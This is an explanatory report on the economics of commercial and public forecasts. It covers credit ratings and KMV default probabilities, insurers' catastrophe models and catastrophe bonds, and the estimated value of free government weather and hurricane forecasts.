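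Moody's does publish numerical default forecasts for companies as a group. In February 2025 it expected the global default rate among speculative-grade companies to fall from 4.8% to 2.2% by the end of the year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Moody's Sees Global Default Rate Falling Below Average in 2025* (2025). A year later, Moody's (2026) assumed the rate would drop below 3% by the end of 2026, so the rate evidently had not reached 2.2%. S&P Global's *Defaults Down, Credit Quality Up* reports 19% fewer defaults in 2025, so Moody's was right about the direction.

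### Default rates by grade

S&P has counted defaults since 1981. These are its figures for companies worldwide, up to 2024:

| Grade | Average one-year default rate | Lowest and highest year | Average five-year default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.00% | 0.00% to 0.00% | 0.34% |
| AA | 0.02% | 0.00% to 0.38% | 0.28% |
| A | 0.05% | 0.00% to 0.38% | 0.39% |
| BBB | 0.14% | 0.00% to 0.99% | 1.36% |
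| BB | 0.56% | 0.00% to 4.24% | 5.75% |
| B | 2.93% | 0.25% to 13.84% | 15.60% |
| CCC and below | 26.12% | 0.00% to 49.46% | 46.53% |

Companies with lower ratings defaulted more often, except that AAA companies defaulted slightly more often than AA companies over five years. So few of either defaulted that the difference means little. S&P measures how well its ratings rank companies by default risk with the Gini ratio, which is 0 if ratings carry no information about who will default and 100% if every defaulter was ranked below every survivor. The ratio averages 82.9% one year ahead and 69.2% seven years ahead.

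That one-year figure is less impressive than it looks. Of the 130 companies that defaulted in 2024 and had a rating at the start of the year, 97 were already rated CCC or lower, and most people who read their accounts would have known they were in trouble. A lender choosing among moderately healthy companies needs a forecast that separates the safer ones from the riskier ones, and a Gini ratio for the whole population gives little idea of how well the grades do that.

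Strictly speaking, nobody can check the calibration of a grade that states no probability, but one can check whether the same grade has meant about the same risk in different places. The grades do worse on that test. Over five years, 1.73% of BBB companies defaulted in the United States but only 0.56% in Europe. Part of the gap may arise because the European record is thin before the mid-1990s, while the American record includes the defaults of the early 1990s. Even so, a bank that lent in both places and based its rates on the global average of 1.36% would have charged its European customers too much and its American ones too little.

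Ratings also do not always change before a company fails. S&P rated Silicon Valley Bank BBB+ a year before it collapsed in March 2023. Fewer than one in a thousand companies with that rating default within a year.

### From a share price to a default probability

KMV took its name from its founders, Stephen Kealhofer, John McQuown and Oldrich Vasicek. They built on a 1974 paper by the economist Robert Merton, who pointed out that shareholders in an indebted company hold something like an option. If the company's assets are worth more than its debts, they keep the difference. If not, they can walk away, and the lenders take the loss. The share price therefore contains information about how close the company is to default.

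Suppose a company's shares are worth $500 million and their price typically moves by 30% in a year (its volatility). The company must repay $100 million within a year and another $200 million later.

The model first estimates the value of the company's assets. KMV did this by solving a pair of option-pricing equations, but for a healthy company the result is close to the value of the shares plus the debt, or $800 million. Shareholders bear nearly all of the gains and losses in asset value, so a typical yearly change is 30% of the $500 million in shares, or $150 million.

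The next step is to decide how far the assets can fall before the company defaults. KMV found that companies often survive for a while after their assets fall below their total debts, because they don't have to repay the long-term part yet. It therefore set the default point at the short-term debt plus half of the long-term debt, which here is $200 million. The distance to default measures the gap in typical yearly changes:

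distance to default = (value of assets − default point) / typical yearly change = ($800m − $200m) / $150m = 4

If asset values followed a bell curve, a fall this large would occur in about 0.003% of years. Real companies collapse far more often, so KMV used its own records of past defaults. If 20 out of 5,000 companies at a distance of 4 had defaulted within a year, KMV would report an EDF of 0.4%, more than 100 times the bell curve's figure. S&P leaves this calibration to its readers.

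If bad news halves the share price and doubles its volatility to 60%, the assets are worth about $550 million, the typical yearly change is still $150 million, and the distance to default drops to 2.3. Even on the bell curve, the probability of default rises to about 1%, some 300 times what it was. A subscriber sees the change the next day, which may be before a rating committee has met.

This speed brings false alarms, since shares often fall and recover without a default. The option theory also matters less than one might expect. In *Forecasting Default with the Merton Distance to Default Model* (2008), Sreedhar Bharath and Tyler Shumway found that a shortcut much like the arithmetic above predicted defaults at least as well as solving Merton's equations. KMV's data on past defaults was probably the hardest part of its product for a rival to copy.

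Moody's now sells the estimates through a service called EDF-X. Most companies have no share price, so EDF-X uses financial statements for private companies, payment records for American companies that publish no accounts, and a benchmark based on general facts about the business when it has nothing else. Subscribers get probabilities for one to ten years ahead and a letter grade worked out from the probability. In a webinar, Moody's used those grades to compare 47 investment funds that lend to private companies with companies rated Baa, its equivalent of BBB. Some subscribers apparently want letter grades even when they have the probabilities.

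### What the two products earn

These are the latest full-year results for the ratings businesses and for Moody's Analytics, which sells research, data and software as well as EDF-X. The S&P figures are from S&P Global (2026).

| Business | Revenue in 2025 | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's ratings | $4.12 billion | 63.6% |
| Moody's Analytics | $3.60 billion | 33.1% |
| S&P ratings | $4.72 billion | 65% |

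Moody's Analytics pays Moody's ratings arm for the right to distribute its material, which lowers the Analytics margin and raises the ratings margin. Without these internal payments, the margins would be about 62% for ratings and 38% for Analytics.

Borrowers pay once for the initial rating and then yearly for monitoring. Moody's earned $2.74 billion in 2025 mainly from initial ratings, on more than $6.6 trillion of new debt. That is about 0.04% of the amount borrowed, or roughly $200,000 on a $500 million bond. Fees vary widely because frequent borrowers negotiate discounts. In the late 2010s, S&P's US price lists had fees of up to about 0.07% for corporate bonds.

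The fee is small next to what a rating can save. If having one lowered the interest rate on that $500 million by just 0.1 percentage points, the company would save $500,000 a year for the life of the bond. Most large borrowers buy ratings from both agencies because many investors' rules call for two. As with FICO's score, this requirement helps explain the high margins, since neither agency can take much business from the other by cutting its price.

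Moody's does not report separately what it earns from explicit default probabilities. It paid $210 million for KMV in 2002, when its revenue was about $1 billion a year. In the mid-2000s, when Moody's still reported KMV as a separate business, KMV brought in roughly $120 million to $140 million a year, less than a tenth as much as ratings. Default probabilities are now part of a revenue line called Research & Insights, which also includes written research and brought in $995 million in 2025. Explicit probabilities therefore earn Moody's less than a quarter of what letter ratings do, and probably much less.

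Vendors' revenue understates how much banks rely on explicit probabilities, because many banks estimate their own. International banking rules let large banks use internal estimates of default probability to calculate how much capital they need. More than 50 banks pool their results through an association, Global Credit Data, whose *Large Corporates PD and Default Rate Report 2025* (2025) covers more than 85,000 large corporate borrowers. To sell to these banks, a vendor has to offer something they cannot get from their own data or the pooled data.

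### Whether borrowers pay for favorable grades

Rating agencies used to sell their grades to investors in printed manuals. Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, and S&P followed for company bonds in 1974. One common explanation is that photocopiers let one subscriber share a manual with many others. The growing use of ratings in regulations also gave borrowers a reason to pay. Charging borrowers solved the copying problem, but it made the companies being graded the agencies' customers.

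Ratings performed worst in structured finance, in which a bank pools thousands of loans and sells claims on the repayments. The agencies gave AAA ratings to the claims that were paid first, because those investors were supposed to be nearly certain of getting their money. Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated Aaa in 2006 were later downgraded. S&P Global reports that, over its whole record, the five-year default rate is 3.49% for AAA structured securities and 0.34% for AAA companies.

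In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), John Griffin and Dragon Tang examined 916 collateralized debt obligations, which are bundles of loans or bonds sold in slices with different levels of risk. One top agency often rated a larger share of a deal AAA than its own main model justified, and the deals with bigger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. This pattern is harder to explain as an honest mistake than a wrong forecast of house prices, which many people made. S&P settled US government claims over its pre-crisis ratings for $1.375 billion in 2015, and Moody's did the same for $864 million in 2017.

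Rating agencies were unusually tempted to give generous ratings in structured finance. A few banks brought them deal after deal, and each bank could redesign a deal or try another agency if it didn't like the first rating. A company that borrows every few years has much less power over Moody's.

Still, who pays has some effect on the ratings of ordinary bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie, compares ratings of the same bonds from the four years when Moody's charged borrowers and S&P still charged investors. Moody's grades were higher on average. Once S&P began charging borrowers, its grades rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was mainly in bonds that would bring higher fees or were of lower quality. This is good evidence that charging borrowers raised S&P's grades, though it can't show which level was right, since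 S&P may have been too harsh before.

Other researchers have compared the big agencies with smaller ones that investors pay. Jess and Kimberly Cornaggia, in *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (2013), found that Rapid Ratings, which sells to subscribers, downgraded companies approaching default sooner than Moody's did, while Moody's ratings were more stable. Han Xia (2014) found that S&P's ratings became more responsive to credit risk after Egan-Jones, another investor-paid agency, began covering the same companies.

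The agencies reply that their business depends on investors trusting the grades, so selling favorable ones would be self-defeating. They also keep salespeople away from analysts. On its *Credit ratings* page, Moody's describes one group that manages the commercial relationship and another that does the rating. The agencies also point out that their ranking of companies by default risk has held for more than 40 years, throughout which borrowers paid for the ratings.

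They can also argue that investors have a stake in the ratings too. A fund that already owns a bond loses money when an agency downgrades it, and a fund limited to investment grade may welcome a generous BBB- on a bond that pays well. Investor-paid ratings would also bring back the copying problem. Moody's now offers ratings that investors and lenders pay for, and it shares them only with subscribers.

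The argument from reputation is the weakest of these because it depends on investors being free to stop using an agency they distrust, and rules that refer to ratings make that harder. More competition doesn't necessarily help. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the grades from Moody's and S&P rose and became worse at predicting default. An agency that expects smaller profits has less to lose by damaging its reputation.

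### What a more accurate model is worth to a bank

A vendor paid by lenders has a simpler task, because a more accurate model makes its customers more money. Roger Stein of Moody's KMV set out how to calculate the gain in *The Relationship Between Default Prediction and Lending Profits* (2005). In his method, a bank ranks applicants by risk and rejects the riskiest first, stopping when it would earn more from the borrowers in the next group who repay than it would lose on those who default.

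Take an invented bank that receives 1,000 applications for loans of $1 million each. Twenty of these companies would default and cost the bank $500,000 apiece, while each of the others would earn it $15,000. Lending to all of them brings a profit of $4.7 million. By the cost-loss rule, the bank should reject anyone whose chance of default is above about 2.9%. Here is how two models might perform at that cutoff:

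| | Ordinary model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters rejected | 11 | 12 |
| Good borrowers rejected | 92 | 84 |
| Losses avoided | $5.50 million | $6.00 million |
| Profits given up | $1.38 million | $1.26 million |
| Gain over lending to everyone | $4.12 million | $4.74 million |

The better model is worth an extra $620,000 per $1 billion of applications. If both models separate borrowers in a smooth and typical way, its Gini coefficient is about six points higher (roughly 66% against 60%). A bank that screens $10 billion a year would gain $6.2 million, and 20 such banks would together gain about as much as KMV earned from all its customers in 2004. As with credit scores, a real bank would gain less because it already has other information.

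In *What Is a More Powerful Model Worth?* (2003), Stein and his colleague Felipe Jordão simulated lending decisions and estimated that a medium-sized American bank would gain millions of dollars a year by adopting a moderately more accurate model. They worked for a company that sold such models, but the method is public, and a bank can repeat it with its own data on defaults and profit margins.

In *Economic Benefit of Powerful Credit Scoring* (2006), Andreas Blöchlinger and Markus Leippold simulated a market in which competing banks use models of different quality to decide whom to lend to and what interest rate to charge, and borrowers can choose between offers. Small differences in the models' accuracy led to large differences in the banks' profits.

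A bank with a weaker default model ends up with too many of the loans it has underpriced. Suppose a company has a 4% chance of default, and one bank estimates this correctly while another puts it at 2%. The second bank quotes a lower rate and wins the loan. When it overestimates a company's risk, it quotes too high a rate and the borrower goes elsewhere.

Blöchlinger and Leippold also calculated how profits change when information from one bank's model leaks to its competitors. Selling the same model to every bank has, in effect, the same result. Each new subscriber reduces the others' advantage, as happens when traders buy the same forecast, and some of the gain passes to borrowers as more accurate interest rates. But a bank that cancels its subscription while its rivals keep theirs starts to get the underpriced loans, so a vendor can keep charging for the model even after it no longer gives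 any bank an advantage.

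## Catastrophe models and loss estimates sold to insurers

Insurers have to set prices before they know what their claims will be. Past claims are a good guide to kitchen fires and car accidents but a poor guide to hurricanes and earthquakes, because the worst disaster an insurer could face has probably never happened to it. Insurers therefore buy simulations of disasters from specialist companies. The two largest vendors are Verisk, an American data company, and Moody's, which bought Risk Management Solutions (RMS) in 2021. Verisk also sells estimates for everyday insurance.

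### Loss costs for everyday insurance

A loss cost is the average amount an insurer should expect to pay in claims for each unit of cover. Suppose a shop insured for $500,000 has a 2% chance of a fire each year, and the average fire costs $100,000. The expected loss is $2,000 a year, or 40 cents per $100 of cover. The insurer adds overheads and profit to this. If these make up 35% of the premium, it charges $2,000 / 0.65, or about $3,080.

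Verisk sells loss costs through ISO (Insurance Services Office), which insurers set up in 1971 as a non-profit to collect statistics for regulators. ISO used to publish complete suggested prices. It switched to loss costs around 1990 under antitrust pressure, so each insurer must now calculate its own overheads and profit.

Insurers buy these figures because few have enough claims of their own to make reliable estimates. An insurer with 1,000 such shops sees about 20 fires a year, and chance alone typically moves that number up or down by 22%. Actuaries traditionally want 1,082 claims before they trust an estimate of how often claims occur, enough to put the estimate within 5% of the true rate nine times out of ten. This insurer would need 54 years to collect that many, but 100 insurers of the same size could do it in about seven months by pooling their claims.

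ISO's customers therefore supply most of its data. According to Verisk's *Form 10-K* for 2025, insurers sent it about 3.6 billion records of premiums and claims that year, and all of the 100 largest US property and casualty insurers were customers. Verisk also processes about 2,000 regulatory filings a year, which spares insurers much of the work of getting their policies approved. Verisk's shares fell nearly 21% in the first weeks of 2026 amid fears that AI would disrupt companies that sell information. But Insurance Journal's *Verisk Downplays AI Disruption Fears as Quarterly Profit Beats Estimates* (2026) reports that analysts saw little risk to the company because its data comes directly from insurers.

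### From a simulated storm to a curve

Pooling data helps much less with hurricanes. If one storm damages 50,000 houses, insurers learn a lot from the claims about how roofs fail but almost nothing about how often such storms happen, because they have observed only one.

A catastrophe model simulates the missing storms. Modelers study where past storms formed, how they moved and how strong they were, then use these patterns to generate a catalog of simulated years, each with its own storms or none. Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026) relies on a catalog of 100,000 years, each a possible version of next year.

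For each simulated storm, the model calculates the wind speed at every insured building, allowing for its distance from the storm's path and the surrounding terrain. Suppose one storm brings 120 mph gusts to a house that would cost $400,000 to rebuild. The modelers estimate from engineering studies and old claims that such gusts cause damage averaging 15% of the rebuilding cost for a house of this type, or $60,000. After a large storm, builders and materials become scarce and repairs cost more, which modelers call demand surge. If that adds 10%, the repairs cost $66,000. The owner pays the first $8,000 under the policy, and the insurer pays the remaining $58,000.

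The model repeats this for every building and storm, and adds up the insurer's losses in each simulated year. Here are the results for an invented insurer, using a small catalog of 1,000 years:

| Insured loss in the year | Simulated years | Years with at least this loss | Chance of at least this loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 900 | 1,000 | 100% |
| $20 million | 60 | 100 | 10% |
| $100 million | 30 | 40 | 4% |
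| $400 million | 8 | 10 | 1% |
| $1 billion | 2 | 2 | 0.2% |

The first and last columns make up the exceedance curve, which gives the probability that the year's loss will reach each amount. The average annual loss is the total over all the simulated years divided by 1,000:

average annual loss = (60 × $20m + 30 × $100m + 8 × $400m + 2 × $1,000m) / 1,000 = $9.4m

The 1-in-100-year loss is $400 million, because ten of the 1,000 years are at least that bad. An insurer has a 1% chance of a loss that large or larger in any year, and a 26% chance of at least one in 30 years. The $400 million figure is a quantile forecast, a value that the outcome should stay below with a stated probability (here 99%). The ten worst years also account for $5.2 million of the $9.4 million average, so the average also depends heavily on rare events.

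Verisk estimates the insurance industry's average annual loss from natural catastrophes worldwide at $171 billion and its 1-in-100-year loss at $477 billion. Verisk (2026) attributes 40% of the average to severe thunderstorms and 27% to hurricanes and other tropical cyclones.

### What buyers do with the curve

Insurers use the average annual loss to set premiums, and the largest losses on the curve to decide how much reinsurance (insurance for insurers) to buy. Suppose the invented insurer can absorb a loss of $100 million but not $400 million, so it asks a reinsurer to cover losses between the two. The reinsurer would pay $300 million in each of the ten worst simulated years. Over the whole simulation, that averages $3 million a year, or 1% of the amount covered, and the reinsurer might charge $7 million a year.

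Under the cost-loss rule, the insurer should refuse the protection because it costs more than twice what it saves on average. The rule works for a grower who faces many frosts of similar size, because the good and bad nights average out. An insurer that would go bankrupt in its first bad year can't rely on that averaging, so it is willing to pay extra. When it decides whether to buy protection, the 1-in-100-year loss matters more to it than the average loss.

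Reinsurers also use the models to combine risks from different places. Verisk's 1-in-100-year losses for five world regions add up to $694 billion, but the worldwide figure is $477 billion because the regions rarely have their worst years together. A reinsurer that covers all five therefore needs less capital than five separate companies would.

Brokers run catastrophe models for insurers seeking reinsurance, and government agencies use them to plan for disasters. Regulators and rating agencies use the loss probability curves from these models to judge whether an insurer could survive a bad year. In the European Union, insurers must generally hold enough capital to keep their chance of insolvency within a year at or below 1 in 200.

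### What the vendors earn

Verisk's revenue in 2025 was $3.073 billion, of which $2.18 billion came from underwriting products and $893 million from claims services such as fraud detection (Wells, 2026, *Verisk caps off 2025 with revenue of $3.07bn*). Underwriting products include catastrophe models and loss costs, along with standard policy wording, property data and other software, and Verisk doesn't report the revenue from each. More than 80% of its total revenue came from subscriptions and long-term contracts.

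RMS gives a better idea of what catastrophe models earn, because they were nearly its whole business. When Moody's (2021) announced that it would buy RMS for about $2.0 billion, it expected RMS to have revenue of about $320 million that year and adjusted operating income of about $55 million, a margin of 17%, compared with over 60% for Moody's ratings. RMS had to employ scientists and engineers to maintain more than 400 models covering 120 countries, whereas a rating agency's main expense is its analysts.

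Vendors negotiate licence fees privately. If RMS had 400 clients, they paid an average of $800,000 each a year, though a global reinsurer would have paid much more than a small local insurer. Verisk estimated in 2021 that insurers worldwide would pay $87 billion for catastrophes in an average year, and RMS's revenue was about 0.4% of that.

### Catastrophe bonds and the price of bearing risk

Insurers can also pass their risk to investors by selling them catastrophe bonds, which makes it possible to compare a modeled probability with a market price. The investors' money goes into a safe account for the life of the bond, usually about three years. They earn interest on it, plus a payment from the insurer, called the spread. If a disaster meets the bond's conditions, the insurer gets some or all of the money. Otherwise the investors get it back.

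Most catastrophe bonds pay out when the insurer's own losses exceed a set amount. Others depend on the losses of the whole industry or on physical measurements, such as a storm's air pressure. Jamaica's government had a bond based on physical measurements, which paid out after Hurricane Melissa in October 2025. It issued a new one for $200 million the following May.

Before the sale, a modeling company estimates the expected loss, which is the share of their money that investors should expect to lose in an average year. Dividing the spread by the expected loss gives the multiple, the market's usual measure of how well a bond pays for its risk. These are averages for new bonds, from Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026):

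| | April to June 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | 7.23% | 6.63% |
| Expected loss | 2.30% | 2.89% |
| Spread minus expected loss | 4.93% | 3.74% |
| Multiple | 3.14 | 2.29 |

Investors in a typical $100 million bond from the second quarter of 2026 received $6.63 million a year and could expect to lose $2.89 million a year. The remaining $3.74 million compensates them for the risk of losing the whole $100 million. The insurer separately pays the company that made the forecast.

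A bond's spread depends on more than the forecast. Between the first announcement and the final sale of bonds in that quarter, strong investor demand lowered spreads by an average of 10.2% from the middle of the range first offered, though the model's estimate would usually have stayed the same. The average multiple also fell, from 4.82 in the second quarter of 2023 to 2.29 three years later. In early 2026 the consultancy Lane Financial described the market as historically favorable to insurers and forecast a total return for investors of about 6%, after three years of double-digit returns (Artemis' *Catastrophe bond market expected total return just 6% for 2026* (2026)).

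The catastrophe bond market reached $65.6 billion in June 2026. If every bond paid the latest average of 3.74% above its expected loss, investors would earn about $2.5 billion a year for bearing the risk, nearly eight times the revenue of the catastrophe modeling firm RMS when Moody's bought it. Catastrophe bonds are only a small part of the reinsurance market.

Some of the investors' pay reflects doubt about the forecast. The safest bond issued that quarter had an expected loss of 0.13%, and no bond paid a spread below 1.95%, so its spread was at least 15 times its expected loss. The riskiest bond had an expected loss of 13.09% and a spread of 26%, about twice its expected loss. The ratios differ partly because investors want a minimum return for locking up their money at all, and partly because forecast errors matter more for the safer bond. If both forecasts were half a percentage point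 too low, the true expected loss would be nearly five times the forecast for the safer bond but only slightly above it for the riskier one.

If a forecast that investors trusted more reduced the average spread on catastrophe bonds by 0.1 percentage points, the insurers who issue them could therefore save about $66 million a year on the bonds outstanding. But the forecaster would first have to persuade investors to trust it.

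### Checking a forecast of rare events

Suppose a model gives a 1% chance of a $400 million year when the true chance is 2%. The reinsurer in the example would collect $7 million a year for cover that costs it $6 million on average, which leaves almost nothing for its overheads or for the risk. The error could take a very long time to detect. Even with a 2% chance each year, there is a 36% probability of going 50 years without such a loss, compared with 61% if the model were right. Fifty years without a loss would therefore be only 1.7 times as likely under the model as under the higher estimate. Detecting the doubled rate at two standard errors would take about 400 years of records, and the buildings on the coast would change in that time.

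Simulating more years makes a loss curve look more precise, but it doesn't correct errors in the modelers' assumptions, which rest on a short historical record. A simulated catalog of 100,000 years has about 1,000 that reach the 1-in-100-year loss. About 300 hurricanes have struck the continental United States since 1851, and only four of them struck as Category 5 storms, the strongest class.

Modelers can test some parts of the model separately, comparing its wind speeds with weather-station readings and its damage estimates with thousands of claims from a single storm. These tests are useful, but they provide little evidence about the hardest question, how often extreme events happen. They also can't reveal a cause of loss that the modelers left out. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005 when the city's levees failed, a possibility largely left out of the models of the time. The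 magnitude 9.0 earthquake in Japan in March 2011 was stronger than the models had allowed for on that part of the fault.

The average annual loss is easier to compare with experience, but a correct model will usually look too pessimistic. In the invented catalog, one year in 25 brings a loss of $100 million or more. A decade has a 66% chance of containing no such year, and its average loss would then almost certainly be below the model's $9.4 million. Real losses have also been below the modeled average. After adjusting past losses for inflation and growth in insured property, Verisk finds that insurers' catastrophe losses averaged between $134 billion and $139 billion a year over the last five and ten years, about a fifth below its estimate of $171 billion. S&P Global Ratings' *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control* also found that a group of large reinsurers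 had kept within their catastrophe budgets for three years. Both findings are consistent with accurate models, but also with models that exaggerate the risk.

Verisk points out that the California wildfires of January 2025 and that year's many thunderstorms fell within the range its models had simulated. This is a weak test, because a catalog of 100,000 simulated years covers almost any plausible event. A better test would check whether losses modeled as 1-in-20-year events happen about once every 20 years across many regions and kinds of disaster. Outsiders would need a long series of old forecasts to do this, but vendors keep revising their models.

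Some revisions are large. Verisk's estimate of the average annual loss rose 27%, from $120 billion in 2024 to $152 billion in 2025. Verisk estimates that the value of insured property has grown about 7% a year, so most of the increase must have come from changes to the models and their data. When RMS released a new version of its US hurricane model in 2011, loss estimates roughly doubled for some insurers, especially those with many customers inland. Hurricanes had not become twice as dangerous, so either the old or the new estimates were badly wrong for those insurers.

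Vendors' models produce different loss estimates for the same buildings, even though they start from much the same historical record. So Florida's state catastrophe fund, which sells reinsurance to insurers there, averages several models and gives the highest and lowest estimates less weight.

An insurer that can choose its catastrophe model has a reason to prefer the one with lower loss estimates, just as mortgage lenders prefer the higher of two credit scores. Lower estimates make the insurer look safer to regulators and help it argue for cheaper reinsurance. The reinsurer can lose money if the estimate is too low, so it will often run a second model before quoting a price.

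### Why insurers pay anyway

Without a model, an insurer usually relies on its own loss history, which is a worse guide. A 30-year record has a 74% chance of containing no 1-in-100-year loss. If the invented insurer's record had no year with losses of $400 million or more, its average annual loss would be about $4.2 million, and an insurer that relied on that figure would underprice its policies by about $5 million a year. Paying $800,000 for a model is therefore a good deal even if the model's estimate is rough. However, an insurer can get some of the benefit without a licence, because its broker will often run a model for it.

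Many insurers relied on recent claims to estimate catastrophe losses until Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992. Within hours, AIR Worldwide, a small modeling company that Verisk later bought, warned that losses could exceed $13 billion, which many insurers thought absurd. The final figure was $15.5 billion, and several insurers went bankrupt.

Regulators have since given insurers another reason to buy catastrophe models. Florida insurers can use a hurricane model to justify rates only if a state commission has accepted it. California used to make insurers base wildfire charges on past losses but now lets them use models, and Verisk's wildfire model has passed the state's review. A new vendor has to go through the same reviews, even if its model is better.

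A common model also makes negotiation easier, because an insurer and a reinsurer can start from the same expected loss and argue about the price of bearing it. Verisk's *3 reasons primary insurers are investing in catastrophe models* (2026) makes this argument to potential customers and says that more insurers are adopting the models their brokers and reinsurers use. A common model also helps investors compare catastrophe bonds. By October 2009, AIR had provided modeling for more than 80% of the catastrophe bonds issued that year (AIR Worldwide, *AIR Provides Risk Modeling and Analytical Services*, 2009). But an error in a common model can lead everyone who relies on it to underprice the same risk at the same time.

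### Open platforms and price pressure

A vendor's software used to run only that vendor's models, so an insurer that wanted a second estimate had to pay for another system and convert its data. Insurers, reinsurers and brokers set up Oasis in 2012 partly to separate models from the software that runs them. Oasis is free, open-source software that performs the calculations common to all catastrophe models, such as applying deductibles and adding up losses. Researchers and small companies can supply the simulated events and damage estimates without building the rest. Some of these models are free, but others need a paid licence.

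The big vendors have also opened their platforms to outside models. In February 2026 Moody's linked its platform to Oasis SaaS, a newly launched online service that O'Donnell (2026), in *Moody's Integrates Oasis SaaS to Expand Catastrophe Model Choice*, describes as industry-owned and vendor-neutral. Verisk bought a multi-vendor platform from Nasdaq in 2025 and renamed it Verisk Model Exchange. It offers more than 400 models from over 20 outside companies and lets users compare the models' results side by side (Verisk (2026)).

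This should push prices down, especially for the software that runs the models. The effect on prices for the models themselves is less clear. A customer who compares three vendors' estimates learns how far they disagree, but not which is right. A small vendor with a more accurate hurricane model therefore has no quick way to prove it, and may have to compete on price, on regulatory approval or in countries that the larger vendors cover poorly. So far, Verisk's sales show little sign of this pressure. Verisk (2026) attributed the growth of its underwriting revenue in the second quarter of 2026 partly to selling more catastrophe products to new and existing customers, and partly to its annual price increase for policy wording, rules and loss costs.

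## Public weather forecasts: what they cost and what they are worth

A catastrophe model estimates how often hurricanes will strike a coast over many years. When a particular hurricane approaches, insurers, like everyone else, rely on free forecasts from a government agency. State weather services give away most of what they produce, so no market price shows its value. Economists have tried to estimate that value from hurricane damage, death records, household surveys and a trial with farmers.

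### What governments spend and give away

The National Weather Service produces most public forecasts in the United States and had a budget of about $1 billion in 2015. Its parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), also runs weather satellites and manages fisheries. NOAA's total budget for 2024 was $6.7 billion, according to WLRN's *Hurricane forecasts have improved dramatically, but federal cuts threaten to stretch NOAA* (2026).

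Other federal agencies pay for weather services and research too. Molina, Letson and colleagues (2021), in *Striving for Improvement*, cite a total of $5.3 billion for 2018, or about $44 per household. They calculate that a median-income household paid about $3.49 of this through its own taxes. Richer households, companies and government borrowing covered most of the rest.

American law puts the federal government's own work in the public domain, so anyone can copy and resell its forecasts. European weather services used to charge for much of their data, but since June 2024 European Union rules have required member countries to release their main weather datasets for free.

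ECMWF, the European forecasting center, produces global forecasts up to 15 days ahead on behalf of 35 countries. Its main ensemble consists of 51 forecasts. In the early 2020s its income was roughly £100 million a year. About half came from its member states, which contribute in proportion to the size of their economies, and much of the rest came from the European Union for climate and air-quality services.

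ECMWF used to sell businesses licences to its real-time data, which supplied only a small share of its income. In 2020 its member states agreed to phase out the licences, and in January 2022 it released part of the data free at a coarser resolution. On October 1, 2025 it opened the whole real-time catalogue. Anyone can now use the data commercially if they credit ECMWF, but companies still pay a service charge if they want ECMWF to deliver the full-resolution data.

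An invented example shows why the member states might accept the loss. Suppose 100 companies each pay €50,000 a year for a licence, which raises €5 million. Another 1,000 companies would each gain €10,000 a year from the data, but the fee keeps them out. They therefore lose €10 million a year in benefits, though supplying them would cost ECMWF almost nothing.

Open data also lets users choose the forecast that suits them. ECMWF now runs an AI forecasting system, AIFS, alongside its physics-based model. *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes* (Olivetti, Messori and colleagues, 2026) found that AIFS was the better choice for users whose protection is expensive relative to their losses, because it gives fewer false alarms, while users with cheap protection did better with a different forecast.

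### Hurricane damage when the forecast is wrong

Molina and Rudik (2024), in *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, studied all 31 hurricanes that struck the continental United States between 2005 and 2022. They reconstructed the official forecasts for the three days before each landfall, using 1,000 possible versions of each storm's path and strength. They compared the forecasts with the winds that reached each county.

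Counties where forecasters expected roughly hurricane-force winds received about $36 million more in federal money for emergency protection than counties with much weaker forecasts. When a forecast was 8 to 10 meters per second too low, the county suffered over $220 million more damage than it would have with a roughly accurate forecast, after accounting for actual wind and rain. Errors of that size, which can put a hurricane one or two categories too low, occurred in about 1.7% of cases.

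A forecast that is too high also costs money, because people evacuate or board up their windows for nothing, but no database records most of that spending. Molina and Rudik solve this problem with an argument from economic theory. Suppose people already protect themselves up to the point where one more dollar of protection prevents one dollar of expected damage. A slightly better forecast leads them to protect a little more or a little less, but near that point the change in their costs and the change in damage cancel out. The benefit that remains comes from smaller surprises, and the researchers can estimate it from damage and recovery costs alone:

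saving per county = 2 × typical forecast error × extra cost per unit of squared error = 2 × 1.4 × $5.49m ≈ $15.4m

This is the saving per hurricane from reducing the forecast's typical error (its standard deviation) by one meter per second. It applies only to counties hit by hurricane-force winds, because Molina and Rudik found no measurable saving elsewhere.

Errors in wind-speed forecasts shrank by about 0.4% a year until 2007, when NOAA, on orders from Congress, set up a program to improve hurricane forecasts. After that, they shrank by about 3% a year. Molina and Rudik estimated what later hurricanes would have cost if the slower trend had continued. In their February 2026 revision, they found that the faster improvement had cut total costs by 19%, or an average of about $2 billion per hurricane. In a newer abstract, they put the reduction at 23%, still averaging $2 billion.

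Earlier versions of Molina and Rudik's paper estimated savings of $5 billion per hurricane. The December 2023 version covered only 18 of the 29 hurricanes from 2005 to 2020, those that reached Category 3 or caused at least $20 billion in damage. Adding weaker storms lowered the average, but it can't explain the whole change. Even if savings had been $5 billion for each of the 18 storms and zero for the added ones, the average over 31 storms would still have been $2.9 billion. The estimated cost of a forecast error also fell by about half. Underestimating the wind by 10 meters per second added $500 million to a county's damage in the old version and $220 million in the new one.

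The new estimate also has weaknesses. Molina and Rudik's damage data come from a database that records losses by month. Four pairs of hurricanes that struck in the same month have identical damage totals, apparently because the database could not separate their losses. Gustav and Ike, for example, are both listed at $21.26 billion for September 2008. If each pair's total combines both storms' losses, the study counts about $40 billion of its $377 billion in damage twice. It is hard to tell which way this would bias the result.

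The theory also assumes that people respond sensibly to forecasts. If many ignore warnings, the protection costs and the damage no longer cancel out. The study covers only wind forecasts and leaves out injuries. FIU News' *What's an accurate hurricane forecast worth?* describes a newer model that includes injuries, which cost $133,066 each on average. In that model, a skilled forecast saves about $200,000 per storm at smaller US military bases, compared with a forecast with no skill.

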